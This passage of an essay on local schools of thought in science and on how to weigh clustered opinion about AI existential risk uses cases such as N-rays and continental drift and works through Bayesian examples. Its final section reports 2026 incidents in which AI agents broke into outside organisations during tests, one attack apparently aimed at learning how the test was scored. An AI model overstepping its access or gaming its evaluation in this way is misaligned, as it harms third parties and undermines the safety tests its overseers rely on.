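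Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University visited the laboratory in 1904. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints his subsequent letter to *Nature*. Wood moved his hand in and out of the rays' path and asked the observer to say when the light changed, but the answers were unrelated to his movements. An observer also said he could see a dim clock face better when Wood held a steel file near the observer's eyes, and still said so after Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood.

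In another test, Wood asked whether he had placed a prism with its edge to the left or to the right. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Guessing would produce three wrong answers one time in eight. A method that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would do so only one time in 8,000. The three trials therefore favour guessing by a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

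In the best-known part of the story, Wood removed the prism in the dark and the observers still found the spectrum in the same place. Laki points out that Wood's account is the only evidence for this. But the case against N-rays doesn't depend on that episode, because so many laboratories had already failed to find them. Confirmations nearly stopped after Wood's letter, which came about eighteen months after the original announcement, although Blondlot kept looking for the rays after he retired in 1909.

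Physicists anywhere could build the apparatus for detecting N-rays, so working in Nancy gave nobody better evidence. The hundreds of papers did not amount to hundreds of separate checks, because most of the observers used the same method. They looked for a tiny change in a faint light when they knew what they were supposed to see. Wood proposed a better method. N-rays were supposed to pass through dry paper but not wet paper, so one person could take a dozen photographs through sealed screens of wet or dry paper while somebody else secretly chose the screen. He thought this would settle the matter in a day, and he found it strange that nobody had devised a convincing experiment in a year of work.

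### Algebraic geometry in Italy

Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques led the Italian work that classified algebraic surfaces. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) calls this classification a historic breakthrough. Castelnuovo and Enriques worked rather like experimenters, constructing many examples, guessing what they had in common, testing the guess on new examples and looking for a proof last.

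Much of this skill was trained intuition, which was hard to share with outsiders or even with students. Fabio Conforto, a close collaborator of Enriques, once told him on a walk that he couldn't see why a statement was true, after they had tried and failed to prove it. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a windowsill and said Conforto might as well say he couldn't see the dog.

This sounds like Blondlot's remark about sensitive eyes, but Enriques really was good at seeing which statements were true. His proofs were less reliable. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, describe a long dispute between him and Francesco Severi over a central theorem about surfaces:

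- In 1904 and 1905, Enriques and then Severi published proofs, which their colleagues accepted for about fifteen years.
- In 1910 Henri Poincaré proved the theorem with methods from calculus. The Italians still wanted a purely algebraic proof.
- In 1921 Severi noticed that both of the early proofs relied on an assumption that nobody had established in full generality.
- In 1938 Beniamino Segre, a former student of Severi's, offered another faulty proof. Enriques and Severi each did the same in 1942.
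- In the 1960s the American mathematician David Mumford completed an algebraic proof, using new methods developed by Alexander Grothendieck.

So the theorem was true, and Enriques's last attempt to prove it contained the right idea, though Severi's contained an error that nobody could repair. Some of Severi's other results were false. In 1946 he claimed to have proved that a surface of degree six in ordinary space has at most 52 nodes, a type of sharp point. The encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry* gives a counterexample, the Barth sextic, which has 65. It also mentions a claim Severi made in 1934, which Mumford refuted in 1968.

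In *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, an email to a discussion list, Mumford (1994) says that the Italian school of algebraic geometry produced deep and correct results for some 50 years before it collapsed. He calls Castelnuovo totally rigorous and says that Enriques openly admitted gaps in his proofs. He mostly blames Severi, whose later books he describes as "full of garbage".

Severi also had unusual power. Goodstein and Babbitt (2012), in *A Fresh Look at Francesco Severi*, mention his eagerness to serve the Fascist regime. He was the only mathematician in its national academy and became president for life of its institute for advanced mathematics. De Toffoli and Fontanari think this let him impose dubious results on his colleagues. The racial laws of 1938 forced Jewish mathematicians, including Enriques and Segre, out of their university posts. Some of the people best able to criticise Severi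 were therefore absent for non-mathematical reasons, much like the dissenters killed by Kelly's tyrant.

Mathematicians outside the Italian school of algebraic geometry took a long time to notice the problems with its proofs, and then couldn't tell which results to trust. In the 1940s and 1950s, Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the subject on firmer foundations. Zariski had studied in Rome with the school's leaders, so he knew its methods. At a congress in Amsterdam in 1954, more than thirty years after Francesco Severi had found a gap in the school's early proofs, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted him so often that he couldn't finish his talk.

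By 1950, the Italian school of algebraic geometry had published false theorems as well as a valuable classification of surfaces, so an outsider would have been wrong to accept or reject all of its work. Knowing who wrote a proof and when would have been more useful than knowing that the author was an Italian geometer.

### Continental drift in the Southern Hemisphere

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. Some of the idea's strongest supporters were in the Southern Hemisphere, above all the South African geologist Alexander du Toit. Most North American geologists rejected it, and many thought it faintly disreputable.

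Du Toit had spent years mapping South African rocks, including fossils of an extinct plant called *Glossopteris* and debris left by ancient glaciers. Geologists had found the same plant and similar debris in South America, India and Australia. In 1923 he travelled through South America on a grant from the Carnegie Institution of Washington and found sequences of rock that closely matched the ones he knew at home.

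Suppose a geologist in Johannesburg accepted continental drift but would have rejected it had she trained at Yale. At Yale she would not have spent her summers looking at these rocks. Like Copernicus's friend, she would have been lucky to have seen the evidence, and that kind of luck would give her no reason to doubt her belief.

But this explains only part of the difference. Du Toit published his comparison in 1927, so American geologists could read it. Many thought the same plants and animals could have reached different continents over land bridges that had since sunk. Many Australian geologists had *Glossopteris* in their own rocks and still doubted drift for decades. Local evidence made drift easier to believe, but geologists who had it could still doubt the theory.

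In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with their ideas of how to do geology. They liked to weigh several hypotheses against one another, and they distrusted Europeans who began with a grand theory and then collected evidence for it. Drift also fitted badly with the model of the crust they used to interpret gravity measurements. Oreskes disputes the common explanation that Americans rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents beneath the crust could carry them, and geologists had accepted ice ages long before anyone could explain those.

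If she is right, the rejection of drift was also a local view. Geologists at Yale could have said that they would probably have taken drift more seriously in Johannesburg, and they should have thought about that. They had less reason to notice that their view was local because they belonged to the larger and more prestigious group.

The evidence that settled the question came from instruments that neither side had in the 1920s. In the 1950s, magnetism preserved in old rocks suggested that the continents had moved relative to one another. In the mid-1960s, ship surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. Some of the clearest records came from the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, where most researchers had opposed drift. By about 1970, nearly sixty years after Wegener's proposal,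 most earth scientists accepted that continents move, but they also agreed that he was wrong about the forces involved and had greatly overestimated the speed.

### Neural networks in Canada

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. Interest in these networks grew after 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised an efficient way of training them. It declined in the 1990s because other methods did as well or better on the problems computers could then handle, and many researchers came to see neural networks as a dead end.

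Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he didn't want to rely on American military funding. Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme on neural networks, led by Hinton. Its members included Yann LeCun in New York. The group was less isolated than popular accounts suggest. Banks had used LeCun's networks to read cheques in the 1990s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also kept working on neural networks.

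The neural network researchers in Toronto had no evidence that was unavailable in Boston. Anyone with a computer could test a neural network, and many people had done so and been disappointed. In Canada the group had modest but steady funding and a few colleagues who shared their belief in neural networks, which gave them time to keep working. A critic in 2004 could fairly have said that the group's members were just keeping one another's hopes up.

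The members attributed the disappointing results to a lack of data and computing power. This was also true, but a critic had little reason to accept it, because supporters of almost any struggling method can say that it needs more resources. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project in Texas called Cyc, which he hoped would acquire common sense once his team had entered enough facts and rules by hand. The team entered millions over several decades, but Cyc never came close to what he had hoped for.

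A public contest in 2012 settled the question for image recognition. Programs had to identify the main object in a photograph and could make five guesses. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network that failed on 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, while the next best team's program failed on 26.2 per cent. Researchers at other universities had assembled the photographs and ran the contest, so nobody had to trust the Canadians' judgment about their own work. Most people who worked on computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. About 26 years had passed since the training method became popular. (That Hinton and Bengio were right about how well networks would learn doesn't show that they are right about AI existential risk.)

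### Economics in Chicago and on the coasts

Economists used to associate the University of Chicago with confidence in free markets, and departments such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley with more support for government intervention. Neither side clearly won. In 1967 Chicago's Milton Friedman argued that governments could not permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s persuaded most economists that he was right, though Edmund Phelps, then at the University of Pennsylvania, had reached the same conclusion independently. Friedman also wanted central banks to control the growth of the money supply. Several tried but largely gave up during the 1980s because the link between money and spending proved unstable.

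It is also unclear how much the views of today's economists depend on their department. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analyses answers from a panel of 41 economists at seven leading departments, including Chicago, Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Chicago's business school asked the panel each week whether they agreed with a statement about economic policy, and had asked 80 questions by October 2012.

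Only 6 per cent of answers directly contradicted the majority view, and on 32 questions nobody contradicted it. Gordon and Dahl count "uncertain" as compatible with the majority, which makes the agreement look stronger. Counting every answer other than the most common one as disagreement raises the figure to 30 per cent.

They also measured how closely each pair of panel members agreed. The average correlation between two members' answers was 0.083. It was 0.008 higher for pairs with doctorates from the same university, and also 0.008 higher for pairs who worked in the same department. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error make a difference much larger than 0.04 unlikely. The answers showed no sign of two camps on questions where free-market and more interventionist economists might be expected to differ.

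Place of training did go with differences in confidence. Members rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and after adjusting for characteristics such as age and expertise, those with Chicago doctorates rated theirs about 1.5 points higher than those with Berkeley doctorates, and MIT graduates 1.3 points higher. So two departments with opposite reputations both seem to have produced unusually confident economists, who nevertheless gave much the same answers as everyone else. An MIT graduate who had gone to Berkeley instead might have believed the same things less firmly.

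Gordon and Dahl found much more disagreement on subjects where economists had published little. The economists they studied were almost evenly split on whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports, which was a new question at the time. On subjects with a large literature, the share of answers that contradicted the majority was about 8 percentage points lower than on subjects with none. We would expect this if economists rely on their starting opinions until evidence accumulates. We would also expect it if a large literature teaches everyone the same mistake, but then we would have to explain why rival departments learned the same one.

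The panel had only about six members from each department, all eminent, and the questions were mostly about policy rather than the theories of recession that used to divide Chicago from the coasts. The results also don't show what economists thought in 1975. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a blog post, reports a different survey, in which economics professors who voted Democratic often gave quite different answers from those who voted Republican. Only 49.3 per cent of the professors opposed raising the minimum wage. Politics may therefore divide economists more than their training does, and most people have political leanings before they choose a graduate school.

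### What separated the outcomes

A failure to reproduce a result elsewhere is strong evidence against it only if the people who tried had what they needed. German physicists had the sparks, prisms and good eyesight needed to look for N-rays, so their failure to see any was strong evidence that N-rays didn't exist. Computer scientists who gave up on neural networks in the 1990s had too little data and computing power, although they had no easy way of knowing this. Their results showed that networks didn't yet work well, which was weaker evidence against the approach than most of them supposed.

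The believers also differed in how they explained why outsiders disagreed. Du Toit's supporters could tell a sceptic to go to South Africa and Brazil and compare the rocks. Anyone with the time and money could do this, as du Toit had with an American grant. But a sceptic couldn't change his eyes. If he failed to see the brightening, believers in the rays took this as confirmation that his eyes were insensitive, so no observation of his could count against the rays. The neural network researchers' appeal to better computers falls in between. Nobody could test it in 2004, but it implied that networks should improve as computers did, and outsiders could watch for that.

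A community may leave a belief untested because it can't yet test it or because it hasn't tried. Geologists in the 1920s had no way to survey the magnetism of the ocean floor, so du Toit can hardly be faulted because the question stayed open until after his death. Blondlot's supporters, however, could have run a blind test in a day. When a community has gone a year without trying an easy test that might refute its belief, an outsider can reasonably lower her confidence in that belief before anyone runs the test.

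In Blondlot's and Severi's cases, it mattered more whether people changed their minds after hearing criticism than whether they allowed it. Blondlot's laboratory demonstrated its experiments for three hours to Wood, a sceptical visitor, and agreed to the tests he suggested, but its members explained away each failure. Severi criticised his own proof in 1921, before he became so powerful, and this helped mathematics more than simply tolerating critics would have.

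Access to better evidence clearly distinguishes the continental drift case from the N-ray case, but a group can be right without it, as the Canadian group was. It also doesn't protect people from error. The Italian geometers knew more about surfaces than anyone else, which made it harder for outsiders to tell when they had gone wrong.

### The cases people remember

These comparisons use a handful of stories whose endings we already know, and which nobody chose at random. People still talk about N-rays because so many scientists made such an embarrassing mistake, and about continental drift because the outsiders turned out to be right. Most wrong local views were neither famous nor embarrassing. A few people in one department held such a view, their students lost interest, and no historian has written about it.

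Judging local schools of thought by the cases historians remember could be misleading. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there have been 1,000 local schools and 100 were right. Historians remember 30 of those 100 because their ideas became important, and 20 of the other 900 because they failed spectacularly. Someone who knew only these 50 would think that local schools are right 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If historians were instead more likely to remember a failure than a success, the same person would underestimate the figure.

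In the email exchange about errors in mathematics, one contributor claimed that he had never met a false theorem that did serious damage, and that the statements with famous faulty proofs had all turned out to be true. Another replied that this was a selection effect, since nobody remembers a false proof of a falsehood. Mumford responded by bringing up the Italian school.

Correct views can also disappear from the sample by spreading too quickly. In November 1895 only Wilhelm Röntgen, in Würzburg, believed in X-rays. He announced his discovery at the end of December, and within weeks laboratories in many countries had reproduced it, so we don't think of the belief as a local school of thought. We call a view local only if it stays in one place for a while, and well-supported views that are easy to check usually don't. An outsider therefore has some reason to be suspicious of a view that has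 stayed local for years although everyone has access to the evidence. That reason is much weaker if, as with drift, outsiders can't easily check the evidence or nobody has yet found a decisive test.

I know of no study that gives the share of all local scientific views that turned out to be right. Researchers would have to list the views concentrated in particular places at some past date, without knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them. They would also have to decide what counts as one view, what counts as local, and how to treat the many views that nobody has settled. Without this base rate, "most ideas like this turn out to be wrong" and "they laughed at Wegener too" are equally poor arguments.

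The closest thing to systematic evidence is about leading scientists rather than places. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to fields in the life sciences when an eminent researcher dies prematurely. The researcher's collaborators then publish less in the field, while people who never worked with the researcher publish markedly more. Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase at 8.6 per cent in an earlier version of the paper. The newcomers draw on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers become highly cited.

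Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's living leader. If so, a field can look more united than it is because the doubters work on something else. Sempere made the same point about people who are unconvinced about AI risk.

But the study doesn't show that the leaders were wrong. It measures papers and citations, and a new approach can attract both without being closer to the truth. The increase of 8.6 per cent is also fairly modest, which suggests that most people who wanted to contribute were already doing so. And outsiders sometimes challenge a leader who is still alive, as Weil and Samuel did during Severi's talk in Amsterdam.

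## What believers and outsiders should conclude about AI risk

Worry about AI is clustered in a few networks, but nobody knows how often local schools of thought turn out to be right, so the clustering alone is not enough to determine how worried to be. A person can still ask how much of her estimate came from other people's agreement, and whether she counted that agreement correctly. The next two cases use invented numbers to show how large the mistake can be.

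### A believer and an outsider

A believer in Berkeley puts AI existential risk at 40 per cent. She got part of the way there by working through the arguments. Then she found that four colleagues agreed and treated their agreement as four independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She later realises that all four learned the case from the same essays and have discussed it with one another for years, so she decides to count them as one signal.

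1. Her present odds are 40 to 60, or 0.667.
2. Her colleagues had multiplied her odds by 1.5⁴, or 5.06. Dividing by this gives 0.1317, or about 12 per cent, which is where the arguments alone had taken her.
3. Multiplying by 1.5 once, for the single signal, gives 0.1975, or about 16 per cent.

If she had reached 40 per cent from the arguments alone, before she knew what any colleague thought, she would have nothing to remove. She might still have an independent reason to think she judged the arguments badly, and on Vavova's principle that would require a different correction.

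Suppose an engineer in Leeds, an outsider, puts the risk at 2 per cent. At a conference he meets ten believers and gives each one's belief a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the ratio in the earlier model of a member's belief as evidence for an outsider when half the members judge for themselves. If the ten opinions amount to n independent judgments, his new odds are (2/98) × 1.5ⁿ.

| Independent judgments among the ten | Outsider's new estimate |
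|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 26% |
| 10 | 54% |

So he should end up at 54 per cent if the ten reached their views separately, and at 3 per cent if they all repeat one source. He can't tell which by counting them, but he could ask each one what first persuaded her and what estimate she would have given before she knew anyone else's.

Some forecasters disclose when other people's opinions have influenced their estimates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), three forecasters estimate when AI will be able to replace the human programmers at a leading AI company. Their estimates depend partly on how fast AI's help to programmers is growing. Daniel Kokotajlo's reading of the survey data suggested that the extra speed doubles about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly out of deference to Eli Lifland and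 another researcher, who thought the growth was slower. Averaging the three forecasters' figures therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice, but readers can allow for that because Kokotajlo disclosed his deference.

The outsider's 2 per cent also depends on where he trained. Perhaps four people in his department dismissed the idea, and he counted them as four independent signals against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5. If they were all repeating one professor's opinion, he should multiply his odds by 1.5³, or 3.4, which raises his estimate from 2 to about 6 per cent before he meets any believers. He and the woman in Berkeley started 38 percentage points apart and are now about ten points apart, although neither has heard a new argument about AI.

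The same correction can also raise a believer's estimate. A university researcher may have thought the arguments supported an estimate of 50 per cent but settled on 40 because everyone in her department thought the subject was fringe.

### Very high estimates and moderate ones

Sempere's point about the lopsided search for arguments was part of a broader case against very high estimates, such as an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, and he thought the community had problems with how it forms beliefs. He still considered the risk important.

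A simple calculation illustrates his worry about chains. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, someone who thinks it 80 per cent likely has to give each of them a probability of about 96 per cent on average, assuming the earlier ones have happened. At 90 per cent each, the probability of catastrophe would be only 53 per cent. Believers often object that a chain describes just one route to catastrophe and there may be several. That's fair, but it helps their case only if the routes don't all depend on the same doubtful concept.

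People with moderate estimates can reply that this hardly affects them. A person who reaches 10 per cent by the same six steps needs only about 68 per cent confidence in each, so she has already allowed for a good deal of confusion.

The reply works less well against selection among arguments. Suppose the search for arguments was so one-sided that everybody should halve their odds. An estimate of 80 per cent would fall to about 67, and a moderate estimate of 10 per cent would fall to about 5. The moderate estimate loses fewer percentage points but almost half its value. It still matters in practice, because a 5 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe would justify a lot of work to prevent it.

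### Deferring to the experts

A more demanding proposal is that people should mostly stop relying on their own view of the arguments. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other epistemic peer. On most subjects, there are experts who know more than you do, and their opinions should count for more than yours.

In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After sharing everything they have noticed about a tree, Adam is 80 per cent confident that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent confident. Lewis thinks both should move to 60 per cent, as the conciliatory view of disagreement recommends, and he extends this view from pairs of people to whole professions. If a hundred people make independent errors of about the same size, their average will typically be ten times more accurate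 than one person's guess.

Lewis sees that modest people can mislead one another. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80 per cent, while Beatrice and Charlie each start at 40. Beatrice moves to 60 after hearing Adam. If Charlie then averages their stated estimates with his own, he gets 60 per cent, although the three original estimates average 53. Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers, the one you reach "by my lights" and the one you reach after taking account of everyone else's. You tell others the first and act on the second. This would stop the believer's colleagues from passing one another's conclusions back to her, but it wouldn't make their estimates independent, because colleagues who each formed a view alone could still have relied on the same essays.

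Lewis asks people who think the experts are biased, "How are you better?" That is a good question for both sides of the debate about AI risk. A believer may say that AI researchers play down the danger because they are paid to build AI, but then she has to explain why being paid to worry about it distorts judgment less. An outsider who says that believers live in a bubble has to explain why his own department wasn't also a bubble.

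It is harder to say which estimate a modest person should adopt. Lewis mentions a similar problem about God. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who have studied the arguments longest, are theists, and many of them may have chosen the subject because they already believed. AI safety researchers are in much the same position. Other AI researchers know the technology but have often thought little about catastrophe, and superforecasters have good records, but on other subjects. Median estimates range from under 1 per cent among superforecasters in 2022 to 10 per cent among AI researchers in 2024, though the questions differed.

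It also matters how opinions are combined. Lewis's proposal to split the difference suggests taking the mean estimate, which among AI researchers is much higher than the median. A commenter on Lewis's essay prefers to multiply people's odds instead of averaging their probabilities, a rule from a paper by Kenny Easwaran and others. The commenter points out that if you are 95 per cent sure of something and meet someone who is 94.9 per cent sure on entirely separate evidence, averaging would make you less sure, which seems wrong.

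But multiplying the odds works badly here. The average of the believer's 40 per cent and the outsider's 2 per cent is 21 per cent, while multiplying their odds gives 1.3 per cent, which is lower than either estimate. This rule treats any estimate below 50 per cent as evidence against the claim. That makes sense if everyone started at 50 per cent, but someone who started at 1 per cent and has reached 40 must have found something that impressed her.

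Still, if both are modest, the believer should revise her estimate more than the outsider should. Her 40 per cent is too high unless she can say how she is better placed than most AI researchers, while the outsider's 2 per cent is within the range of expert opinion. By the same standard, someone who puts the risk at one in a million would be too confident.

Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give up modesty. He makes an exception for modesty itself and concedes that this is inelegant. It is also uncertain whether people need his advice, but another commenter quotes a review of laboratory research that found 45 studies where people gave too little weight to others' opinions and only four where they gave too much. Lewis would take this as support, since it suggests people are naturally immodest. It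 also makes the Berkeley believer look unusual, though it is probably easier to ignore a stranger in an experiment than four friends at work.

### Judging the arguments directly

Yudkowsky defends the opposite policy. Lewis summarises him as holding that expert communities fail fairly often and that a careful outsider can reliably tell when they have. A sympathetic commenter adds that good ideas can take decades to spread through a field, so experts' lack of interest in an argument may only mean that it hasn't reached them. On this view, someone who thinks the case for AI risk is bad should say which step fails, and the number of people who accept the case is irrelevant.

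Lewis answers that if an argument is as powerful as its supporters think, it should persuade experts who hear it. This test has given mixed results on AI. Hinton and Bengio came to take the danger very seriously, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project studied the case for weeks and hardly changed their views. Lewis credited the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong, with "one big win" on AI, but thought its record on other subjects was poor. He also complained that its members dismissed outside experts while deferring to a few "thought leaders" of their own.

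If a researcher says that a certain method of controlling AI would fail, others can check her reasoning or run the experiment instead of counting opinions. But an overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on how much weight to give dozens of such claims, and careful people who know all of them still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Someone who judges the arguments for herself and arrives at 40 per cent should be able to say what she thinks the others got wrong.

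### Who has been right about AI so far

A better record on settled questions would be an independent reason to trust one group over another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

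| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. All four outcomes surprised people for much the same reason, that language models improved faster than they expected, so the evidence in the experts' favour is nearer to a single ratio of about 3. Multiplying the four ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would treat the outcomes as independent, which is the mistake the believer made with her colleagues.

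Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

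Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. At the end of 2025 the institute asked a new panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent is five, and that earlier systems had together already solved three.

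A later result doesn't depend on so few problems. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

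*AI 2027*, which came from inside the AI risk community, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on a well-known coding test would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5. Revenue, though, grew slightly faster than predicted. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at between 70 and 90 per cent. The forecasters were grading themselves, and the result depends a good deal on which measures they include. Lifland says in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so it wasn't just a deliberately fast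 story.

The community's forecasts haven't always been too fast. Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast estimated when AI would match humans, based on the computing power that would require. She assumed that better methods would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but a review quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the grading post puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Her assumption came mainly from one paper, about a type of task on which progress had already slowed.

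Kokotajlo also forecast in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, except for some dates and a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. People also remember this forecast partly because it did well.

Still, *AI 2027* came closer to the actual pace of AI progress than many sceptical forecasters did. If the outsider puts the risk at 2 per cent mainly because he expected AI to improve slowly, he should raise his estimate.

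### From forecasting AI to forecasting catastrophe

The outsider's estimate may also be low because he thinks people would keep control of very capable AI. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.4 per cent because he sees a 20 per cent chance that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity this century, and a 2 per cent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. If progress convinces him that such AI is certain to arrive, his estimate rises only to 2 per cent. He would have to change his mind about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond to it to get near 40 per cent.

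People seem to separate the question of how much AI will affect society from whether the effect will be good. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute's superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than the experts did, and ended up close to the experts' forecasts. But about 70 per cent of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive.

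The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, in the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their worry about extinction were close to zero. Accuracy on the settled questions therefore gives little reason to prefer either the believers' or the sceptics' estimates of catastrophe. This may change when more questions are settled in 2030, though many of those also concern what AI can do. Another commenter on the grading post pointed out that its authors could check their predictions about test scores and revenue, but had no comparable way to check a claim that an AI system shares its developers' aims.

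### What the incidents of 2026 add

The incidents of 2026 bear on this second question more directly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents are first-order evidence that current AI systems can attack real targets their developers did not intend them to attack, and that leading companies can fail to prevent it. People can learn from this evidence without trusting the AI risk community's general arguments.

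How far such incidents should move anyone depends on how much likelier they were if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe than if it won't. If they were twice as likely, the believer would rise from 16 per cent to 28, and the outsider from 6 to 12. But a sceptic can say that every powerful new technology has accidents and that companies learn from them, in which case the incidents might be only slightly likelier if a catastrophe is coming. Nor should anyone double the odds for each incident, because similar companies train similar systems in similar ways, and one weakness could explain them all.

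METR reported in August that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at discovering how the test was scored. That is worrying, because developers rely on tests to check whether a system is safe. But the attack falls far short of what most stories about extinction require, which is an AI system that pursues a lasting goal of its own, hides from everyone who looks for it and defeats a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI also found out what had happened and moved to contain its agents. A believer will answer that a more capable system might not have been caught, and the events of July don't show whether she is right.

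Before the next generation of systems arrives, the believer and the outsider could each write down what they expect. If developers repair their tests and training and the break-ins stop even as the systems become more capable, that would favour the outsider's view. If the break-ins continue after the repairs and become harder to detect, the outsider should move towards the believer's view.
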